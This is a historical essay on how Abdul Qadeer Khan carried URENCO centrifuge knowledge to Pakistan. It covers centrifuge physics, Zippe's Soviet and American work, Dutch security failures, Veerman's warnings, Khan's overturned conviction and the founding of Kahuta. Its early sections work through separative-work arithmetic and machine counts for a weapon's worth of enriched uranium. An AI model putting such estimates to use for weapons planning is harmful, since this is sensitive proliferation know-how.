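# The A.Q. Khan network and the spread of weapons know-how by individual engineers

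## The gas centrifuge and what its builders must know, 1940s–1960s

Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021) was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor of URENCO, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriches uranium for power stations. He took URENCO's gas centrifuge designs to Pakistan, where he ran the plant that enriched the uranium for the country's first nuclear weapons. A network around him later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. His case is often cited as a warning about how far a single engineer can spread a dangerous technology.

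Whether it deserves that standing depends partly on what a country must know to build centrifuges and how much of that knowledge one person can carry, on paper or in his head.

### How a centrifuge separates isotopes

Natural uranium is a mixture of two main isotopes, forms of the same element that differ in weight. About 0.7% is uranium-235, the lighter isotope, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a country that wants a uranium bomb has to separate them by their difference in weight, which is little more than 1%. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains at least 20% uranium-235, and weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90%.

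A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium in gas form. The operator feeds uranium hexafluoride, a compound of uranium and fluorine that readily turns to gas, into a hollow cylinder called the rotor, which spins at very high speed inside a vacuum. The heavier molecules concentrate slightly closer to the wall than the lighter ones. A circulation along the length of the rotor multiplies this effect by carrying gas richer in uranium-235 to one end and poorer gas to the other, and two outlets draw off the two streams.

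Engineers measure how well a machine does this by its separation factor, which is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the product divided by the same ratio in the waste. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives 1.2 to 1.5 as typical. Enriching natural uranium to 90% means raising the ratio from about 1 in 140 to 9 in 1, or some 1,250 times, which is far more than a single machine can do. Plant designers therefore connect centrifuges in a cascade, in which each stage enriches the output of the one before. The same paper puts the number of stages needed to reach weapons grade at only 30 to 40, even with first-generation machines. But a rotor holds just a few grams of gas at any moment, so each stage needs many machines side by side to produce a useful amount.

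This is efficient by the standards of the 1940s. Gaseous diffusion, the method the United States chose during the Second World War, pushes the same gas through porous barriers and achieves a separation factor of at most 1.004 per stage. Diffusion plants were huge and used enormous amounts of power. A centrifuge plant uses little electricity and leaks little gas, and Wood and colleagues think detecting one is impractical unless its location is already known.

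### How many machines one weapon takes

The standard measure of enrichment is the separative work unit (SWU). It depends on the amounts of product, waste and feed (P, W and F, in kilograms of uranium) and on the fraction x of uranium-235 in each:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The physicist Paul Dirac derived V, the "value function". It is zero for an even mixture and grows as the mixture becomes purer in either direction, so the formula counts the purity of both of a plant's output streams and subtracts the value of the feed.

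Making 1 kg of 90% uranium from natural uranium at 0.711%, with 0.3% uranium-235 left in the waste, requires (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218.25 kg of feed, because all the uranium-235 that goes in must come out again. Of this feed, 217.25 kg leaves as waste. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so the separative work is roughly 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or 193 SWU. Producing 25 kg, which inspectors commonly treat as enough for one weapon, takes about 4,800 SWU and 5.5 tonnes of natural uranium.

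In Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* (2004), the analyst Jack Boureston reported Western officials' estimate of 1–2 SWU a year for the G-1, an early German centrifuge that inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) equated with the P-1, Pakistan's first model. At that rate, producing 4,800 SWU in a year would take between 2,400 and 4,800 machines. Other published figures tend to be higher. The plant outputs in Wood and colleagues imply closer to 3 SWU per machine, assuming the same waste level, which would reduce the number to about 1,600. At 1–2 SWU per machine, a plant with a thousand machines would need roughly two and a half to five years for its first bomb.

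So a rotor has to keep running at full speed for months or years alongside a thousand others, not just reach that speed in a laboratory.

Most of the separative work in making weapons-grade uranium goes into enriching natural uranium to the few per cent that a power reactor needs. The builders of a reactor-fuel plant have therefore already learned to do most of what a weapons plant does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* points out that both kinds of plant use the same machines. Companies had a good commercial reason to develop the centrifuge.

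### Explicit and tacit knowledge

None of the theory above was secret for long. *Review of the gas centrifuge until 1962. Part I* traces its development through several countries. Dirac worked out the maximum output of a machine, Karl Cohen and Irving Kaplan showed that a production centrifuge works best with an internal counterflow, and a wartime German project and a post-war Soviet one refined the theory of how to create that flow. Cohen published Dirac's results in a textbook in 1951, so anyone with a good university library could have done the calculation in the previous section that year.

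Builders could not learn from published work how to make a rotor that survives. Output rises steeply with speed, so a designer wants to run the rotor as close as possible to the speed at which it would burst. A longer rotor also separates more, but as it speeds up it may pass through speeds at which it bends and shakes. In either case, a slight imbalance can wreck the rotor.

*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) applies to nuclear programmes the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge used by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols and so store, copy and pass on in documents or files. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", and people acquire it by doing the work or by working next to someone who already has it. A drawing of a rotor is explicit knowledge,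 which Khan could copy and a stranger could read. The skill of machining, balancing and assembling rotors so that they run for years is largely tacit, so a workshop with perfect drawings may still produce many rotors that fail.

Carrigan gives the example of Iran, whose engineers had both the documents and the materials but still had a significant number of centrifuges go out of balance and disintegrate. They eventually traced the fault to technicians who had assembled the parts without gloves. The traces of sweat and skin on the parts were enough to unbalance a rotor at full speed.

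The Iranians lost machines and, by Carrigan's estimate, probably some weeks because they did not know the rule about gloves, but they worked it out unaided. The rule also fits on a single line of a manual. Some of what writers call tacit knowledge is therefore merely unwritten, and once it is written down the next team can learn it by reading. Other parts, such as a machinist's feel for his material, do seem to need practice. The distinction matters for judging Khan, because a person who leaves with documents takes only the explicit knowledge unless he has also done the work.

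### Jesse Beams and the machine that would not last

The United States failed to develop a reliable centrifuge even though it had the documents, the money and the leading expert. Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, was the first to separate isotopes by centrifuge, in 1934. He put his rotor in a vacuum, which stopped the stray heat currents that had spoiled earlier attempts. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, gave him its centrifuge work. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) writes in *Zippe’s Centrifuges* that Beams's project received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion in 1941. His machines did separate uranium, but they broke down after short runs, and according to the Nuclear Museum, the Army ended its support in January 1944. Kemp (2009), in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, writes that the United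 States had led in centrifuge design but abandoned the technology while it was still immature.

Wellerstein's essay summarises a later history by R. Scott Kemp, a physicist who studies proliferation. Kemp faults Beams for starting from a poor preliminary design and never developing it far enough. He argues that the engineering that eventually made the centrifuge work mostly dated from around 1900, so Beams could in principle have used it. Wellerstein also blames the way the Manhattan Project was organised. It tried every method of enrichment but gave each one to a single laboratory under a single eminent scientist, and if that scientist missed the answer, nobody else was looking for it.

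### Zippe in the Soviet Union, 1946–1956

The answer came from captive scientists and technicians from Germany and Austria. The Soviet Union had collected them at the end of the war, some from detention camps, and put them to work on its bomb programme. One of them was Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist. In the summer of 1946 Manfred von Ardenne, a German physicist who ran a Soviet research institute on the Black Sea, got him out of a camp near Moscow. Zippe took charge of the institute's experimental work on rotors, under the physicist Max Steenbeck.

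Progress was slow at first. A returned prisoner named Kaiblinger, apparently a skilled machinist, described the project to American intelligence in an account that the National Security Archive (2012) has published among its declassified papers. He recalled a German colleague who thought industrial-scale use of the centrifuge was unrealistic. But by 1952, according to Zippe's later account, the team had kept a small group of machines running for more than 1,000 hours.

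Wellerstein lists three changes: the rotor turned on a different bearing, it could settle into a smooth spin instead of being forced onto a fixed axis, and an electromagnetic drive powered it. He credits the ideas to Steenbeck and their execution to Zippe. None of the changes needed exotic material, and Wellerstein sees no single "secret" in them. *Who Invented the Centrifuge?* (Broad, 2004) likewise describes gradual advances without any moment of revelation. Russian accounts give Zippe a smaller part still. They divide the credit among Steenbeck and the Soviet scientists Isaac Kikoin and Evgeni Kamenev, and say Zippe built prototypes for two years from 1953. The machine bears his name in the West mainly because he brought it there.

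### Zippe in the West, 1956–1960

The Soviet authorities released Zippe in 1956 and kept his notes. He began working with Degussa, a German firm, and at a conference in 1957 he learned that his Soviet team had been far ahead of Western engineers. American intelligence had noticed him. Early that year the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, brought him to Washington to describe the Soviet work in full, and in 1958 it recruited him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia, where Beams still worked.

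The reconstruction took about two years, from 1958 to 1960, in a small laboratory. In the first year Zippe, Beams and a colleague, A. R. Kuhlthau, wrote a report that included a diagram of the machine. Zippe wrote a progress report with photographs in July 1959.

Up to a point, Zippe did carry a weapons technology across a border in his memory, but his case was unusual. He had spent about ten years on the problem, directed the experiments himself, and knew from experience which design worked and roughly why the alternatives failed. He arrived in a country with good workshops, at the laboratory of the man who had more experience with fast rotors than any other American. He also had only to build single machines that ran well. In February 1960, engineers at Union Carbide, which managed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the AEC, could find no sign that anyone had successfully run even two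 centrifuges connected together.

Union Carbide then took on that problem as well. According to Kemp's history, as cited by the National Security Archive, a team of at most 15 people working from the Soviet design learned within 15 months to make all the components in-house, and built and ran a cascade at 80% efficiency. This result is arguably more telling, because Zippe had needed a decade of practice, whereas the team needed 15 months, a design already shown to work, and the backing of one of the best-equipped industrial contractors in the world.

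The AEC had paid for the project partly to find out how easily other countries could do the same. In 1960, and again in 1964 after its own team had succeeded, Union Carbide estimated how long three classes of country would need to build a small secret plant and produce enough uranium for a weapon.

| Class of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, unaided | 1964 estimate, with knowledge of American work |
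|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Y: limited industry | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Z: little industry | Egypt; in 1964 also Pakistan | 8 years, with help from a class X country | Not possible | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

By these estimates, technical knowledge from abroad shortened a programme by three years for West Germany and two for Brazil. Pakistan could manage a nine-year programme with foreign knowledge, advisers and equipment, but none without that help. Because the estimate combines all three, it doesn't show the effect of documents alone. These figures were the judgements of one contractor's engineers, and no country had yet tested them.

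Drawing on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could now build the basic machine of the 1960s without foreign help. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he dated this change to the 1970s and 1980s, as machine tools and manufacturing improved. He thinks the remaining difficulty is running a research and development programme at all, which Libya and possibly Iraq failed to do. If he is right, a stolen design mostly saves time. But Khan left Europe near the beginning of this change, when a stolen design may still have helped Pakistan a good deal more.

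### Secrecy and the founding of URENCO

By 1960 the design was reaching Europe through several channels. Zippe's project in Virginia was unclassified and its reports were open to anyone. He and Beams exchanged information with Degussa and the West German atomic ministry as well as the AEC. Carrigan notes that Iraqi scientists later worked from the specifications in Zippe's 1960 report. According to an AEC report published by the National Security Archive (2022), British officials, who had given up on the centrifuge some years before, came to Virginia for talks in November 1959 and found the process attractive again. The report also mentions informal discussions with Degussa's director of research and with the heads of two existing European projects, Wilhelm Groth in Bonn and Jacob Kistemaker in the Netherlands.

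American officials had begun to regret this openness. In December 1959 C. L. Marshall, the AEC's director of classification, argued in *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge* that new centrifuge designs had to be secret because they would give an "unfriendly nation" a way to separate uranium with little energy. A colleague estimated that 20 to 30 other countries had the necessary skills. But the AEC could classify only American work, and its staff believed that West Germany, whose research was open, had the most complete centrifuge programme in the world.

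So Washington asked its allies to join in. Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, describes the negotiations behind a "gentlemen's agreement" in 1960–61, under which the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands all classified their current and future centrifuge research. The Germans worried that secrecy would make people suspect a military programme, and were furious when the talks leaked to the press, but they went ahead. Hardly anyone involved expected the agreement to keep the technology completely secret. British experts pointed out that enough information was already public for a country to build centrifuges that were inefficient but could still produce HEU. John McCone, the AEC's chairman, doubted that governments could regain control of the secret but thought it "worth trying".

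Inside the United States, controls on centrifuge information were tight. By late 1966, Burr reports, only 495 Americans had ever held a clearance for it, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons. The controls also meant that Zippe, who had brought the technology to the country, would have had to become an American citizen to continue his research in Virginia. He refused and went back to Europe, where he and his colleagues spent the 1960s making the machine faster and more durable.

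European governments wanted the centrifuge to make fuel for their power stations. They were uneasy about buying all their reactor fuel from the United States, which had a near-monopoly on enriched uranium in the West, and with centrifuges a medium-sized country could afford to enrich its own. On 4 March 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo, named after the Dutch town where one of the first plants would stand, and agreed to develop the technology together. The following year their industrial partners, British Nuclear Fuels, Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN) and the German firm Uranit, founded URENCO.

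The new company's secrets were the detailed designs of newer, more productive centrifuges and the experience of making and running them in large numbers. It could not keep secret the centrifuge's principle, its theory, or the simple machine that Zippe had described in print. The newer designs existed on paper, and people outside URENCO handled them, because UCN gave engineering and production work to other firms. A veteran of the programme quoted in Nuclear Engineering International says that soon after the treaty UCN was "in a hurry" to set up a German machine, the G-2, in the Netherlands. One of UCN's contractors, the Physics Dynamics Research Laboratory, hired Khan in 1972.

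## From the Netherlands to Pakistan, 1972–1976

Khan joined the Physics Dynamics Research Laboratory, known by its Dutch initials FDO, in 1972, after eleven years in Europe. Born in Bhopal in British India, he had moved to Pakistan in 1952 and to West Berlin in 1961 to study. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer 2005), he then took a degree in metallurgical engineering at the Technical University in Delft in 1967 and a doctorate at the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium in 1972. FDO employed him as a specialist in metals; he was not a specialist in isotope separation.

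FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory owned by the engineering group VMF-Stork, developed manufacturing techniques for UCN, the Dutch partner in URENCO. Khan did metallurgical research there to support that work. An MP defending URENCO in the House of Commons pointed out that Khan "was never employed by Urenco" (Hansard, 1979), but Khan's job at the contractor gave him access to much of URENCO's knowledge.

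### What he could see

Khan started work in May 1972, and by Laufer's account he visited UCN's enrichment plant at Almelo within a week to learn how the machines worked and what requirements the metal parts he was supposed to strengthen had to meet. He had no official clearance, but he went many times with his employers' consent.

FDO seems to have been just as relaxed on its own premises. Its technical photographer, Frits Veerman, later told his supervisor he was surprised that a foreign colleague handled information about enrichment equipment, since Veerman himself had needed security vetting to see it. This account comes from the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo in which government lawyers reconstruct Veerman's story from the surviving files. So in practice, Khan's access depended mostly on whether his managers trusted him.

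The fullest evidence of what Khan saw is a secret report that investigators wrote for several Dutch ministries in July 1979. A radio programme obtained the report, and VPRO Argos' *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005) quotes it at length. The investigators concluded that Khan had been in a position to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges.

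Translation gave Khan some of his best opportunities. According to Laufer, UCN asked him in late 1974 to translate documents at Almelo on two German centrifuges, the G-1 and the more advanced G-2, into Dutch. He had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. The 1979 investigators described another job, at FDO. The firm needed English versions of Dutch reports on how to manufacture certain parts, and Khan volunteered his wife as translator. He took the reports home, although some were classified confidential. FDO's head of personnel, who was also its security inspector, later listed the reports that "Mr or Mrs Khan" had translated.

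Some of those reports concerned the 4M, which in 1979 was still the most modern Dutch centrifuge. This became a political issue because the Dutch government had maintained for decades that Khan left with outdated designs. According to Argos, a handwritten list of his assignments shows "translation of reports" for the 4M from 1975, along with research on metals, on the drive, and on welded joints in the piping that links a cascade. The website Kernenergie in Nederland notes that the version of the findings the government gave parliament in 1980 did not mention the 4M.

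Argos took the list as proof that Khan carried 4M technology to Pakistan. The list proves that he worked on the machine and that reports on making its parts were in his house, but not that he copied the drawings. The investigators wrote only that he might have seen them. Stronger support came from the journalist Mark Hibbs, who concluded in January 2005 that Iran and Libya had both obtained 4M know-how through Pakistan, according to Argos's summary of his article in the trade journal *Nuclear Fuel*. Laufer instead traces Pakistan's first machine to the German G-1. Khan had handled documents on both designs.

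### From the letter to Bhutto to the departure

India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. In September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his services. The translation job at Almelo came after that letter, so Khan had already volunteered to work for another government when he began translating the German designs. It is harder to say whether he had meant to collect secrets before then. Laufer reports that Dutch intelligence began watching him soon after he joined FDO because he kept asking for technical information unrelated to his own projects, but curiosity would also explain that.

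The Nuclear Museum's *A. Q. Khan* describes Khan's last year in the Netherlands as a period of gathering information, and several events of 1975 fit this description. According to Veerman, Khan asked him in the middle of that year to come to his house and photograph centrifuge drawings. In August, a Pakistani diplomat in Belgium began ordering centrifuge components from URENCO's suppliers. Khan was still at FDO, which suggests that he was already passing on their names, although Pakistan could have found some of these firms without him. In October, FDO moved him away from enrichment work. Laufer attributes the transfer to growing concern among the Dutch authorities and mentions a report that Khan had asked suspicious questions at a nuclear trade show in Switzerland.

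Khan left the Netherlands for Pakistan on 15 December 1975. FDO apparently thought he was on holiday, and he remained its employee until March 1976. The lawyer who later defended the firm told the Ministry of the Interior that the criminal investigation of FDO concerned parts it had sent to Pakistan at Khan's request while he was supposedly on leave there.

### What he carried

Khan brought Pakistan drawings, a list of suppliers, personal contacts and his own experience. The evidence is weakest for the drawings, which he is famous for.

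**Drawings.** Laufer writes that Khan left with copied blueprints for centrifuges and other components. When the *Washington Post* named him in 1979, it wrote only that he had "probably" taken blueprints, according to *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (Mian 2007). Veerman's account of the drawings at Khan's house and FDO's list of translated reports make copying likely. But Dutch officials never recovered the papers from Pakistan, so nobody has been able to compile an inventory. The best evidence that he took designs, though indirect, is that Pakistan later built machines resembling URENCO's. The resemblance reveals little about how complete his set was when he arrived, or how much he filled in afterwards by writing to people in Europe.

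**Suppliers.** According to Laufer, Khan also had contact details for nearly 100 companies that made centrifuge components or materials. The *Washington Post* had mentioned "lists of subcontractors" in 1979, without qualification. Pakistan's orders support the claim, since many went to Dutch companies that Khan knew. The list may have been as valuable as the drawings, because a company that had made a part for URENCO employed machinists who already knew how to make it, and a customer could buy the part without learning to make it.

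The documentary evidence is strongest on Khan's contacts. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who became one of his main suppliers, appears in the 1979 annexes as a visitor in connection with Khan's work on cascade piping. After Khan left, he wrote to former colleagues for help. *WOB*, the Dutch campaign group Stop Wapenhandel's collection of released government files, lists some of these letters, a summary of FDO's later deals with Pakistan, and a letter of recommendation that FDO had written for him. Khan seems to have kept the goodwill of at least some people at the firm.

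Khan had worked for about three and a half years on the metallurgy of centrifuge parts, and FDO's list of assignments documents this fairly well. He could probably judge whether a supplier's material was suitable and talk to manufacturers in their own technical language.

Khan's practical experience covered only some of the centrifuge's parts. He had not managed an enrichment plant, and none of the assignments that Argos reports involved operating a cascade or developing a complete centrifuge. He had seen Almelo as a visitor and knew the G-2 largely from documents. Zippe, by contrast, had spent a decade building rotors and watching them fail before he went to Virginia. Much of Khan's value to Pakistan therefore lay in explicit knowledge and in knowing whom to ask. Pakistan would have to develop the skill of assembling thousands of machines and keeping them running, or hire people who had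 it.

### Frits Veerman's warnings

Veerman is often described as the man who warned the Dutch about Khan in time. "In time" is the doubtful part.

The Ministry of the Interior accepts that in 1975 he telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. When nothing happened, he rang again. The ministry could not establish whether he named Khan in either call. In 1976 he raised the matter with his supervisor during a car journey, but only in general terms, because he knew that the supervisor got on well with Khan. He gave the parent company's directors a detailed account in September 1976, nine months after Khan had left. An officer of the BVD, the Dutch domestic security service, was in the room.

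Veerman told the police in 1980 that he had informed his superiors while Khan still worked at FDO, but the 1979 government inquiry and a later one by the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority both date his full report to September 1976. The ministry's lawyers noted that his recollections became less consistent over the years. They cited his biographer, Dirk van Delft, who sympathises with him but doubts that the Netherlands could have stopped Khan merely by taking Veerman seriously. Van Delft thinks better intelligence work by the BVD might have stopped him.

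In mid-1977 Veerman showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him to photograph things that were state secrets. Veerman told the BVD that a director had asked for the letter several times and said it would be better to burn it, since it could be dangerous for FDO if the police got hold of it. Veerman refused to hand it over. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job on 1 July 1978. He gave his correspondence with Khan to the BVD in July 1979.

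It took another four decades for an official body to side with him. The National Ombudsman rejected his complaint in 1986, having examined the conduct of the BVD but not that of his employer. On 7 July 2020 the Whistleblowers Authority recognised him as a whistleblower. It found that his report had plausibly caused both the change in his duties and his dismissal, according to the written answers in Van Raak and Ollongren (2020), *Vragen van het lid Van Raak (SP) aan de Minister*.

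Veerman also accused the state of intimidating him and said that the BVD and the police had questioned him about 30 times. The security service's files record three interviews. He died in February 2021, a few months after the authority's decision and before the Dutch Ministry of the Interior ruled on his complaint. In the ministry's *Beslissing op klacht*, the minister, Kajsa Ollongren, rejected the complaint for lack of evidence but called it tragic that the affair had marked his life.

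### What the BVD knew

If Laufer is right that the BVD was watching Khan from his first months at FDO, the agency had far better grounds for acting than two anonymous calls to a secretary. By October 1975 someone was worried enough to have Khan moved to other work, but he was still free to travel and kept whatever he had at home.

The Dutch were also slow to tell their partners. In January 1980 a British MP asked why the Netherlands had waited four years before informing London of the breach. Margaret Thatcher replied that a Dutch working party had looked into how far officials in The Hague had "fully appreciated" the significance of Khan's activities (Hansard, 1980). Her answer allows that individual officials may have known parts of what he was doing without anyone putting them together.

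The BVD also appears to have had little information once a serious inquiry began. Notes from its leadership meetings (BVD, 1979) record that officers wanted to interview Khan's wife but found she had already left the country, and that a long conversation with his brother produced almost nothing new. The ministries released the interdepartmental working group's original 1979 report on 22 December 2005, at parliament's request, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*. Farah Karimi, a GreenLeft MP who read it, compared it to the script of a very bad spy film in which everything that could go wrong did.

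### The conviction and its reversal

Prosecutors in Amsterdam decided in February 1981 to bring Khan to court. They did not seek an arrest warrant, because they saw no prospect of extradition. They also opened preliminary investigations into two firms, FDO and Van Doorne's Transmissie.

The best account of the case is *Rapportage vermissing strafdossier A. Khan bij de rechterlijke macht in Amsterdam* (2005), which the Dutch state archives inspectorate (Rijksarchiefinspectie) wrote after the criminal file went missing. On 14 November 1983 the Amsterdam district court convicted Khan in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison. He appealed, and on 28 March 1985 the court of appeal declared the original summons void, which also annulled the verdict. Prosecutors dropped the case that August.

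The appeal judges had ruled on a procedural fault, not on whether Khan was innocent. An MP later said that the prosecutors had sent the summons to the wrong address. According to Laufer, the prosecutors did not try again because they could not serve a summons on a man under the protection of the Pakistani state and could not obtain any of the documents he had taken.

Even the original verdict may not have settled what those documents were. The inspectorate describes the charge as taking secret data, but the parliamentary intelligence committee said Khan was suspected of acts intended to obtain secret data on the centrifuge project (Tweede Kamer, 1981). A court could convict him of such acts using letters like the one Veerman kept, without deciding what had been in Khan's luggage in December 1975.

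The file might have contained the answer. In January 2004 two of the judges who had tried him asked to see it, and the archivist could not find it. He first told them that someone had borrowed it about ten years earlier and never returned it, then that the archive must have destroyed it on schedule. The inspectorate could not determine which was true, but found that the core of the file should have been kept permanently. It also stressed that its inspectors repeatedly came across similar record-keeping failures, and not only at the Amsterdam courts. That makes an innocent explanation plausible, though it hasn't satisfied everyone.

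### The claim that the CIA protected him

In August 2005 Ruud Lubbers told Argos that he suspected the CIA had interfered in the case. Lubbers had been minister of economic affairs from 1973 to 1977, when Khan was at FDO and then left, and prime minister from 1982 to 1994, when the courts tried the case and the prosecutors abandoned it.

The usual claim is that the Americans asked the Dutch to leave Khan alone so that they could follow him and learn more. Laufer's chronology includes a version in which American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him. However, the chronology appeared a month after Lubbers spoke, so it may not be independent of his account.

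Accounts of what Lubbers said also vary. In a January 2006 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, Krista van Velzen of the Socialist Party (SP) described him as alleging heavy American interference. Hans van Baalen of the liberal VVD understood him to think that the CIA might have been involved and had in effect tipped Khan off in order to track him. A Labour member cited press reports of a much weaker claim, that Lubbers had heard nothing from the CIA and therefore assumed he did not have to have Khan prosecuted. Lubbers was recalling events of twenty or thirty years earlier and could have confused an assumption based on silence with an explicit request.

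The justice minister, Piet Hein Donner, had told parliament that he knew of no source supporting the claim. Van Velzen objected that he had cited a study of the files and then, months later, admitted that the criminal file was gone. Her objection weakens his denial, but the missing file is not evidence that the CIA was involved. The SP's *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016) still called for the secret services' official auditor, which can read their files, to investigate the CIA's influence and explain why Khan had gone free.

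Lubbers's claim may be true, and it would explain why the Dutch moved a suspected spy to another job instead of arresting him. Ordinary caution about arresting someone on suspicion would also explain it, as would embarrassment at the firm that had let him take classified reports home. In written answers to the Ministry of the Interior, a retired detective who had worked on the Khan case blamed the Dutch cabinet of the 1970s rather than Washington. Without a document from either government, Lubbers's recollection is not enough to support the conclusions that popular accounts draw from it.

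The timing also limits how much an American request could have changed. Laufer places the two interventions in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Khan was already in Pakistan and its engineers were building or running centrifuges. Only an arrest before 15 December 1975 could have kept him from joining them. Even an arrest that October would have come a year after Khan studied the German designs, and after Pakistan began placing orders with European suppliers in August. It would have deprived Pakistan of Khan and any papers still in his house, but perhaps not of everything he had learned.

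## Building the enrichment plant at Kahuta, 1976–1998

Khan reached Pakistan in December 1975 with designs, supplier contacts and experience with some of the centrifuge's parts. Pakistan took about seven more years to obtain weapons-grade uranium of its own, and other people did much of the work. The state paid, the army built the plant, other scientists worked on the designs, European firms sold the equipment, and China contributed uranium and a bomb design.

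### The project Khan joined

Pakistan decided to develop nuclear weapons in about 1972, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and pursued plutonium and enriched uranium in parallel. Bhutto gave the work to the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC) under a new chairman, Munir Ahmad Khan, who was not related to A.Q. Khan. Extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel requires a reprocessing plant. The United States pressed other countries not to help Pakistan build one, which may be why enrichment grew in importance.

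The PAEC started a centrifuge project in 1974 under Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a nuclear engineer. By early 1976 a small group of physicists was working on it at an air force base near Rawalpindi. One of them was Ghulam Dastagir Alam, a theoretical physicist with a doctorate from University College London. He had never seen a centrifuge and knew of them mainly from Beams's work. According to Pakistani accounts, the PAEC asked Alam to review the drawings and components that Khan had brought, and he reported that they were incomplete and partly wrong. The same accounts say he had a first rotor spinning by April 1976.

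Alam fell out with Khan in 1981, so he may have made the drawings sound worse than they were. But his verdict is plausible, because Khan had worked on some parts and seen reports on others, and papers collected that way would have gaps. After getting a rotor to spin, the Pakistanis took another two years to make a centrifuge that enriched uranium.

The best evidence that the centrifuge project began before A.Q. Khan led it is a handwritten letter he wrote to Munir Khan in June 1976, a month before taking over, describing the project's status. The Pakistani scholar Mansoor Ahmed reproduces the letter in *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb*.

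Krepon wrote in *The Battle of the Khans* (2012) that Khan found it difficult to work under Munir Khan or anybody else. After a series of conflicts, Bhutto gave him control of enrichment, independent of the PAEC. Laufer's chronology for the Carnegie Endowment (2005) dates the founding of Khan's Engineering Research Laboratory to 31 July 1976. Alam and other members of the earlier group moved to the new laboratory. General Muhammad Zia ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977, renamed it Khan Research Laboratories (KRL) in 1981. The PAEC continued to work on plutonium and the design of the weapon.

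### What the state supplied

Khan had unusual freedom to spend public money. According to Fitzpatrick's *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (2007), the state authorised, supported and funded his purchases for Pakistan's own programme, but he largely decided for himself what to buy. Pakistani embassies in Europe helped with the buying until at least the late 1990s.

Libya may have provided some of the money. Estimates of its contribution range from $100 million to $500 million in *Eating Grass* (2012), a history of the programme by the retired brigadier Feroz Hassan Khan, according to Arms Control Today's *South Asia's Distinctive Arms Race*. The wide range suggests that nobody outside the two governments has seen accounts. In 1979 Pakistan denied that Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, had paid for a centrifuge plant.

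The army chose Kahuta after Brigadier Zahid Ali Akbar surveyed the country around Rawalpindi and recommended the site, which was remote but within easy reach of the city. Army engineers did the early construction work. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reported that the French ambassador and his first secretary went to see a ruined fort near the construction site, where half a dozen unidentified men beat them with clubs. The ambassador lost part of a tooth. At the time, Pakistani officials were also insisting that A.Q. Khan did not exist.

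The government also faced foreign pressure. In April 1979 the United States cut off economic and military aid after Zia refused to cancel or suspend the Kahuta project, according to MERIP's *Pakistan’s Nuclear Fix* (1986). Washington became much more accommodating after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, because it wanted to supply the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. In a 2009 television interview quoted in the Deccan Herald's *US overlooked Pak nuke programme*, Khan said the war "had provided us with space to enhance our nuclear capability" and that without it Pakistan could not have built the bomb so early. His statement carries some weight because he usually credited the programme's success to himself and his team.

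### From prototypes to weapons-grade uranium

Pakistan had almost no industry suited to the work. In a television interview transcribed in Aaj News' *Dr Abdul Qadeer Khan Discusses Nuclear Program in TV Talk Show* (2009), Khan called the country's industrial infrastructure at the start "nonexistent". He wrote in an Arab News article, *The road to Pakistan's uranium enrichment*, that his staff ordered equipment, made the first prototypes, set up a pilot plant and drew up plans for the main plant at Kahuta all at the same time. This approach saves time if the prototypes work, but if they fail, much of the equipment already on order may be useless, so only a well-funded buyer can afford the risk.

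Khan is also the source of many of the programme's dates. Aftergood's *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan’s Nuclear Program* (2009) took several from a television interview with Khan, and Jha (2009) reported another from a written account Khan gave his wife. The Wisconsin Project's *Pakistan Nuclear Milestones, 1955-2009* repeats some of Khan's dates and adds one of its own.

| Milestone | Khan's date | Other dates |
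|---|---|---|
| Khan's laboratory founded | | 31 July 1976, in the Carnegie Endowment's chronology |
| First enrichment of uranium | 6 April 1978 | 4 April 1978, in the Carnegie Endowment's chronology |
| First weapons-grade uranium | 1982 in the written account; "early 1983" on television | 1984 for enriched uranium from the Kahuta plant, in the Wisconsin Project's list |
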